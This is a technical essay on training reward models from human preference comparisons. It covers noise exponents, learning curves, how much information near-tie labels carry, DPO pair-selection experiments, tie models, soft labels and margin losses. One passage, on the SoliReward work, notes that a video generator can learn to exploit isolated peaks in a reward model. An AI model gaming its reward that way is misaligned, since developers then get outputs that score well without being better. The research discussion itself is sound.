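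Near-duplicates are the main reason to suspect an exponent below 1. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same social media motto word for word. Similar texts don't always have similar rewards, since one wrong number can spoil an answer. But if many prompts produce nearly interchangeable responses, the density of reward gaps could rise steeply as the gap approaches zero.

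Even with a = 1, the number of close pairs affects when the faster rate begins. In the variance argument for mistake counting, the n^(−2/3) bound drops below the slow-rate bound only after about 4C²V labels, where V is the VC dimension and C is the constant in the Tsybakov condition. For the smooth spread, C is 1.3, so this takes about 7V labels. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would be large enough if V were below about 6,000, or below about 600 if near-duplicates tripled the share of very close pairs. A large neural network has a far greater VC dimension than either, so we can't tell from this argument which rate such a network will follow.

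Most of a reward model's errors may also be unrelated to near-ties. For its final evaluation, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 clear preferences about answers that did or didn't use a person's stored memories. Existing reward models predicted 58.8% of these correctly on average. A logistic model with about a dozen features, trained on the study's own labels, predicted 72.8%. Label noise can't explain the 14-point difference, since both were tested on the same labels. The existing models apparently hadn't learned how people want an assistant to use their memories. More labels of the kind those models were trained on might not help, whatever the noise exponent.

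The measurements are consistent with a rate of n^(−2/3) for a suitable model class, but they don't establish it. They don't support the 1/n rate that holds under the Massart condition. For a large network trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, coverage and model errors could easily hide the difference between a slow and a moderately fast rate.

### Why learning curves haven't settled it

Developers could also train reward models on datasets of different sizes and measure the rate directly. The rates describe excess error, which is the gap between a model's accuracy and the ceiling, so developers would need to know the ceiling as well as the accuracy. The table shows a hypothetical reward model with a 76% ceiling and excess error that shrinks like n^(−1/2). The other columns show the best fits to its first five accuracies when the exponent is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 and the ceiling can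 vary.

| Labels | n^(−1/3), ceiling 78.1% | n^(−1/2), ceiling 76.0% | n^(−2/3), ceiling 74.9% | n^(−1), ceiling 73.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 68.2% | 68.0% | 67.9% | 67.7% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| 20,000 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 40,000 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| 80,000 | 74.2% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 1,280,000 | 76.6% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

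Up to 80,000 labels, all the fitted curves stay within 0.5 points of the hypothetical model. A test set of 2,000 labels measures accuracy with a standard error of about one point, which is too large to distinguish them. All four ceilings are compatible with an agreement of 73%. The curves are even harder to distinguish if the reward model can't represent the true reward, because its accuracy then levels off at an unknown height below the human ceiling.

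The problem is smaller when the error has a known limit. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measured how the error of a learned reward fell with more data in a reinforcement learning environment, and fitted an exponent of about 0.96. Prediction errors of this kind should approach zero if the model is flexible enough, so the slope of the curve gives the exponent. But that experiment didn't use human comparisons, so its exponent isn't evidence about near-ties in preference data.

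In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published learning curves for reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The much larger reward model that had supplied the labels scored these picks, and the researchers recorded the largest improvement in that score.

This improvement grew roughly like √(log n). For the smallest model with noiseless labels, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels, about a third of them wrong, the improvement followed the same form, and the formula explained 95.1% of the variation.

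This doesn't show that near-ties are harmless for learning rates. The theory of Aouad and colleagues starts from the fact that n comparisons can involve at most 2n responses. Even with perfect labels, the best of 2n draws from a normal distribution improves only like √(log n). Noise affects the constant in the improvement they can guarantee, but not the upper bound. The √(log n) law is compatible with any noise exponent because it describes how many good responses the labels can help find, not how quickly a model stops misordering pairs from a fixed population.

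The experiment also doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fits about as well as √(log n), explaining 99.0% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.4% with noisy ones. Both formulas grow without limit, but a curve whose distance from a finite ceiling shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.054) would match √(log n) over this range of sample sizes to within about 0.3% of the total rise. Aouad and colleagues didn't include curves with a ceiling in their comparison.

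Splitting accuracy by preference strength would make learning curves more informative, because each grade has its own ceiling. In the three-day experiment, the ranges for slight and strong preferences didn't overlap. If accuracy on strong preferences levels off far below their ceiling, near-ties probably aren't the main obstacle. If it quickly approaches that ceiling and the remaining errors are mostly on slight preferences, near-ties are a more likely cause. Estimating these ceilings would still require repeated votes at each grade.

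### The data that would decide it

The most useful dataset would have many votes on each of many pairs. Distinguishing a margin of 0.05 from a coin flip takes 1,051 independent votes per pair, by the approximation in Lee. Doing this for 1,000 pairs would take about a million votes, while all of HelpSteer3 took at most about 200,000.

A thousand pairs would be enough for a useful estimate of the exponent a. Under the Tsybakov pattern, halving the window around 50% multiplies the share of pairs inside it by 2^(−a). In the smooth spread, about 134 of the 1,000 pairs would have win probabilities between 40% and 60%, and half of those would lie between 45% and 55%. Sampling variation in the pairs would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.12. In the pile-up, 77% of the pairs in the wider window would also lie in the narrower one, so the experiment would easily distinguish the two populations.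 The estimate would cover margins between 0.05 and 0.1, the range that matters for a reward model whose win probabilities are still off by several percentage points, but it might not hold for much smaller margins.

The votes have to be independent. Lee calculates that if votes on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then replacing n₀ independent votes takes

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

votes. With a correlation of 0.0001, 1,051 votes become 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough. Annotators who share an employer and a set of guidelines could easily have correlated votes, so the votes should come from many separate groups. Asking some annotators again after several days would help separate stable tastes from indecision. Every annotator should make a choice and also be able to mark the pair as a tie, and the published data should include all votes before any filtering.

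The closest existing data come from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 independent votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. That is enough to study wide windows, but a response in an exactly tied pair would get between 40% and 60% of the votes only 77% of the time, and a response with a 70% win probability would still fall in that range 19% of the time. All the prompts are open-ended, and they found high disagreement on average, so near-ties may be more common there than in a typical preference dataset.

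To connect the exponent to a learning rate, researchers would also need to train reward models on pairs from the same population, repeatedly doubling the number of labels from a few thousand to at least several hundred thousand. The pairs with about a thousand votes each would serve as the test set. Since their win probabilities would be known to within about 1.5 points, researchers could calculate excess error by adding up 2|δ| over the misordered pairs and dividing by the number of all test pairs. They would no longer have to guess the ceiling, and they could separate errors on clear pairs from errors on near-ties.

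## Should near-tie pairs be dropped or kept?

Developers have to decide whether to drop or keep near-ties before anyone has measured the noise exponent of their data, and there are theoretical arguments for both. Clear pairs are easier to order correctly, and labels on near-ties are mostly noise. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a near-tie can contain much more information about the size of reward gaps than a label on a clear pair.

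Some uses of a reward model don't need those sizes. Sun and colleagues argue that choosing the best response requires only the right order, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order is good enough. The sizes do matter when developers train a chatbot under a KL penalty.

### How much information a label contains

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and readability. Statisticians use the Fisher information of a label to measure how much it narrows down the weights. With a single feature, it is

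p(1 − p) × x²

where x is the difference between the two responses in that feature. After n such labels, the variance of the estimated weight is about 1 divided by n times this number. With several features, a matrix of products of feature differences takes the place of x².

If two pairs have the same feature difference, the information in their labels differs only through p(1 − p), and a label on an exact tie contains about 14 times as much information as one on a pair with a reward gap of 4. But feature differences and reward gaps usually grow together. For example, two drafts that differ by one comma have almost the same features and almost the same reward. The last column of the table assumes a single feature with a weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the reward gap.

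| Reward gap | Win probability | Information, feature difference of 1 | Information, feature difference equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

In this case, the best pairs have a win probability of about 92%. Near-duplicates and pairs with an obvious winner are almost useless.

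When answers differ in several features, a near-tie can also be a trade-off. One answer may be more accurate and the other easier to read, and the two advantages cancel. Such a pair has a large feature difference but a gap near zero, so its labels are very informative about how much accuracy people will give up for readability. Filtering only by the gap removes these trade-offs along with near-duplicates.

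Votes can also split because annotators aren't paying attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by an attention factor β. This multiplies the maximum information per label by β², so halving attention cuts that maximum to a quarter. At β = 0, the labels contain no information about rewards, however close to 50% the votes are.

### Choosing which pairs to label

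Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight ways of choosing pairs for a reward model. Their preferred method, D-optimal design, picks the batch whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the labels measure every combination of features reasonably well. The alternatives included choosing the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50% and choosing those with the largest predicted gap.

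In each round, the researchers used each strategy to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained a small network on top of a language model's representation of the text. They measured how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did best and varied less between runs than the other strategies. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should compare varied responses with moderate reward gaps, which fits the simulation on connectivity by Pukdee and colleagues.

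Comparing responses to different prompts improved every strategy, most of all the one that picks pairs near 50%. The information formula may explain this, because answers to different prompts can be equally good without being similar.

An existing reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, so they don't show how well people would label the chosen pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) has the same limitation. It found that labeling pairs with small predicted gaps worked better, but it used a synthetic judge and assumed that every label costs the same. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that human labeling takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair and costs $0.10 to $0.70. If a near-tie costs $0.70 and a pair with a gap of 2 costs $0.10, the clearer pair provides about three times as much information per dollar at the same feature difference.

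### What filtering doesn't change

Removing near-ties from the training set can make the training pairs satisfy the Massart condition. But excess error depends on the noise exponent of the pairs on which developers test or use the model, and filtering the training set doesn't change those pairs.

Dropping near-ties from the test set as well as the training set can create a large apparent improvement. Suppose 60% of pairs are clear, with a win probability of 90%, and 40% are near-ties, with a win probability of 52%. A model trained on all pairs orders 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the near-ties correctly. A model trained only on clear pairs orders 97% of the clear pairs correctly but does no better than chance on the near-ties.

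| Test pairs | Trained on all pairs | Trained on clear pairs | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 86.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Near-ties | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| All pairs | 71.8% | 72.6% | 74.8% |

A team that removes near-ties from both its training and test data would see accuracy rise from 71.8% to 87.6%. On the original test set, filtering the training data raises accuracy by only 0.8 points. Removing near-ties from the test set alone raises the original model's accuracy by 14 points, although its excess error increases from 3.0 to 4.0 points.

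Never training on close pairs does limited damage. If win probabilities are spread evenly and developers remove all training pairs between 40% and 60%, guessing on such pairs adds one percentage point of excess error. However, more labels on clear pairs may not reduce that error unless the model can learn from them which response is better in close pairs.

A Bradley–Terry model can estimate the gap between two near-tied responses by comparing each with a third, but this takes many more comparisons. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 direct comparisons. If annotators compare A and B only with C, it takes about 3,700 in total, because the estimate then depends on the small difference between A's 88.1% chance of beating C and B's 87.0% chance.

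Filtering by votes causes a different problem because it exaggerates preferences. Suppose developers collect three independent votes per pair and keep only unanimous pairs. If the first response is preferred 60% of the time, it gets all three votes 21.6% of the time and the second response does 6.4% of the time, so the first wins 77% of the pairs that remain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this filter exactly triples every reward gap without changing the order. It is also a poor way to remove exact ties, since it keeps a quarter of them.

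### Experiments that select pairs by gap

Most recent experiments on selecting pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO divides each response's probability under the chatbot by its probability under the reference model, treats a multiple of the logarithm of that ratio as the reward, and fits it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

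These experiments mostly favour large gaps. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained chatbots on three sets of 5,000 pairs whose scores from a language model differed by 1, 2 or at least 3. Larger gaps gave better results, which the paper attributes partly to scoring errors, since a small error is more likely to reverse a close pair than a clear one. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with three sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

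Larger gaps might help only because they come with better chosen responses. Xiao and colleagues tested this by varying the rejected response while keeping the chosen one two standard deviations above the prompt's average. Rejecting a response one standard deviation above average gave a length-adjusted win rate of only 34.6%, and wider gaps did significantly better. Even the poor recipes didn't make the chatbot worse than it was before DPO.

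This is weak evidence about reward models. When the rejected response is also good, DPO trains the chatbot away from a good answer. When the two responses are very similar, DPO can even lower the probability of both, an effect called likelihood displacement. Training a separate reward model has neither effect, since it doesn't change what any chatbot writes.

Pang and colleagues also found a use for close pairs. Their method, MixDPO, trains on pairs in order from the largest gap to the smallest. For the 7,387 closest, it drops the comparison and trains the chatbot to imitate the preferred response. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, as judged by GPT-4.1. Discarding the closest pairs instead gave a lower win rate than MixDPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO, at 16.6%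 against 20.4%.

Imitation ignores the rejected response, so the improvement shows that the preferred texts were useful but doesn't show whether the preference labels were. The method was also sensitive to the cut-off for close pairs. When the researchers treated about 18,700 pairs as close instead, the AlpacaEval rate fell to 6.5%.

By contrast, *HPS* (2025) argues for concentrating on the hardest rejected responses, because separating the preferred response from its closest alternative also helps the model reject worse ones. That argument depends on correct labels, and if annotators split 51 to 49, the "rejected" response is the better one almost half the time.

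### Ties as a third outcome

If annotators can declare a tie, developers can model it instead of discarding it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added two classical tie models to DPO. In Rao and Kupper's model from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. For some ν of at least 1, the probability of a tie is

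(ν² − 1) / [(1 + ν·exp(−Δ)) · (1 + ν·exp(Δ))]

Davidson's model from 1970 makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. For some ν of at least 0, the probability of a tie is

2ν / [exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + 2ν]

Rao–Kupper reduces to the Bradley–Terry model at ν = 1, and Davidson does at ν = 0, where ties are impossible. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. The table uses these values, and its last two columns show the average information per vote about the reward gap under Davidson's model.

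| Reward gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Information, ties dropped | Information, ties used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 0.064 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 5% | 21% | 0.014 | 0.052 |

Declared ties add the most information when the gap is large. Around a gap of zero, the tie probability barely changes with the gap, so tie votes don't help measure the gap. When the gap is around 4, each tie is evidence that it is smaller.

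Dropping ties does not change the order of responses under either Davidson's model or the Rao–Kupper model. Whether it changes the size of the gaps between their scores depends on how people decide to call a tie. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the correct gaps. Under Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, a true gap of 2 looks like 2.8.

Chen and colleagues tested these models on translation and summarisation. For each source sentence, they used the two translations with the most different quality scores as a clear pair and the two with the most similar scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made translations worse. Treating them as ties avoided this loss and kept the chatbot closer to the reference model.

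Training only on clear pairs also made the model overconfident about close ones. For Chinese–English translation, at the weakest penalty tested, the learned gaps on held-out tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13 with DPO on clear pairs and 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper version. The Rao–Kupper version recognised 72% of the tied pairs, compared with 33% for DPO, but it classified 74.5% of the clear pairs correctly, compared with 87.1% for DPO. All these ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show which tie model describes human annotators better.

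Teams building reward models for images and video have tried similar ideas. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often assigns large reward gaps to tied videos, while a loss that accounts for ties keeps those gaps near zero. *SoliReward* (2025) adds tied pairs of good videos. It argues that training only on pairs with a winner keeps widening the reward gaps and can create isolated peaks in the reward, which a video generator then learns to exploit.

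*EditReward* (2025) turns a tie between two edited images into two examples with opposite winners, one for each image's strengths, and reports smoother training. For a model with only one overall reward, two opposite labels have the same effect as one label halfway between them. Any further benefit would have to come from learning each quality separately.

### Soft labels and constructed ties

A soft label replaces the winner with a number y between 0 and 1. For a learned gap x, the loss is

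y · log(1 + exp(−x)) + (1 − y) · log(1 + exp(x))

and it is lowest when the model's win probability equals y. If three of five annotators prefer the first response, y = 0.6. Multiplied by five, this loss is the same as training on the five votes separately, so it preserves all their information. Recording only the majority winner doesn't. For a true win probability of 60%, the majority of five votes favours the better response 68% of the time, which inflates the learned gap from 0.41 to 0.77.

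Another option is to keep a declared tie as a soft label of 0.5. *RENEW* (2026) compared this with dropping ties when training a model to predict how simple environments change. A tie meant that two predictions had exactly the same error. The effect was small and inconsistent. On the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085, with overlapping confidence intervals both times.

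Ties can help much more if developers construct them for a purpose. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from relying on spurious features, such as emojis that often appear in preferred answers without making them better. Because more data from the same source doesn't remove this reliance, they created pairs of equal quality that differed only in the spurious features, and picked each winner at random.

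A constructed tie corrects the model with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap the model assigns between the two responses. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so Moya and colleagues selected the ties with the largest gaps. They tested this with DPO on a small Llama model, using test data in which the spurious features pointed to the worse response. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on a hotel recommendation task and 68.4% on a task with inserted emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 random ties.

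These results are compatible with the harm that Chen and colleagues found, because the tied translations in that study differed in many ways and had a fixed winner, while constructed ties differ only in features that shouldn't matter. Developers can't get the same benefit by keeping the near-ties that annotators happen to produce, and constructing reliable ties for ordinary text remains an open problem.

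### Margins that depend on preference strength

Developers can also keep every pair with a winner but require a larger learned gap when annotators stated a stronger preference. For a required margin k, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(k − x)), where x is the learned gap in favour of the preferred response. The margin makes learned gaps harder to interpret. If k = 1 whichever response wins, a win probability of 60% leads to a learned gap of 0.73, compared with 0.41 without a margin.

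Khorasani and colleagues combined such margins with a learned scale for each prompt. Their loss divides k − x by this scale, so a larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to how far the gap is from the required margin. They fit the scale to the errors of five auxiliary chatbots, each trained on four fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest. The best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length.

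They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with DPO and with each alternative. A Skywork reward model then compared the answers of the model trained with each alternative to those of the DPO-trained model.

| Method | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins, length adjustment and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Same, without the learned scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
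| SimPO (length adjustment, no reference model) | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Fixed margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| ODPO (another margin method) | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| MMPO (another margin method) | 48.9% | 45.8% |

The 800-prompt results are the fairer test because the researchers used the 400 prompts to choose the winning version. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, that version had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 17.8% without the learned scale.

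Margins alone seem to contribute little. With a smaller Llama model, fixed margins won only 50.6% of the 800 comparisons against DPO. Each method had a single training run, and the winning method needed extra computation for its auxiliary chatbots. The training data contained no zero labels, so the experiment compares ways of using preference strength but doesn't test whether to keep ties.

### More votes or more pairs

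*Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes a typical choice for developers with a budget of 12,000 labels. They can label 12,000 examples once, or label 4,000 examples three times and take the majority vote.

In theory, it is better to label each preference pair once than to collect repeated labels. If every pair has a win probability of 60%, the majority of three labels is right 64.8% of the time. By the variance argument for mistake counting, this reduces the number of pairs needed for a given misordering rate by a factor of 2.2. But each pair takes three labels, so the total number of labels rises by 37%.

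Taking the majority of three votes also discards information about the gap between the two responses. The majority retains 75% of the information in the three votes when the responses are exactly tied, but only 37% when the gap is 2. Training on all three votes avoids this loss, but three labels on different pairs would cover more features than three votes on one pair.

These calculations assume that votes are independent and that a second vote on a pair costs as much as a vote on a new pair. Repeated votes look better when suitable pairs are scarce, or when some annotators are careless and others can outvote them. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of labelling objects in images, concludes that repeated annotations don't always help but can be useful on a tight budget.

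Careful labelling can still matter more than the number of pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of a larger collection, outperformed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Curation can correct wrong labels and improve the mix of prompts, so this result doesn't show that removing near-ties caused the improvement.

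### Matching the choice to the goal

When the goal is to order clearly different responses, developers can safely skip most near-duplicates, and they save the most by doing so before paying for labels. Once they have the labels, they have less reason to discard them, because a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model correctly learns a small gap from a near-tie. Dropping close pairs makes more sense if the model memorises individual labels or if an unreliable automatic judge supplied them.

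The case for keeping close pairs is much stronger when the goal is to measure reward gaps, especially for trade-offs between different qualities. Developers should train on individual votes or vote shares. They should also model declared ties if they know roughly how annotators use that option. Unanimity filters, majority labels and added margins inflate the gaps. In training with a KL penalty, inflated gaps have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

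**Choosing among many good candidates.** Training only on pairs of good and bad answers provides little direct evidence about which of two good answers is better, so some comparisons between good answers are worth keeping. If the concern is that the model scores answers by length or formatting, constructed ties address it more directly than ordinary near-ties.

For training a chatbot directly with DPO, the experiments support using well-separated pairs in the preference loss. Close pairs may still be useful as examples to imitate, or as ties if the loss can handle them.

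For any of these goals, the test set should keep its close pairs, even if developers also report accuracy on clear pairs separately.
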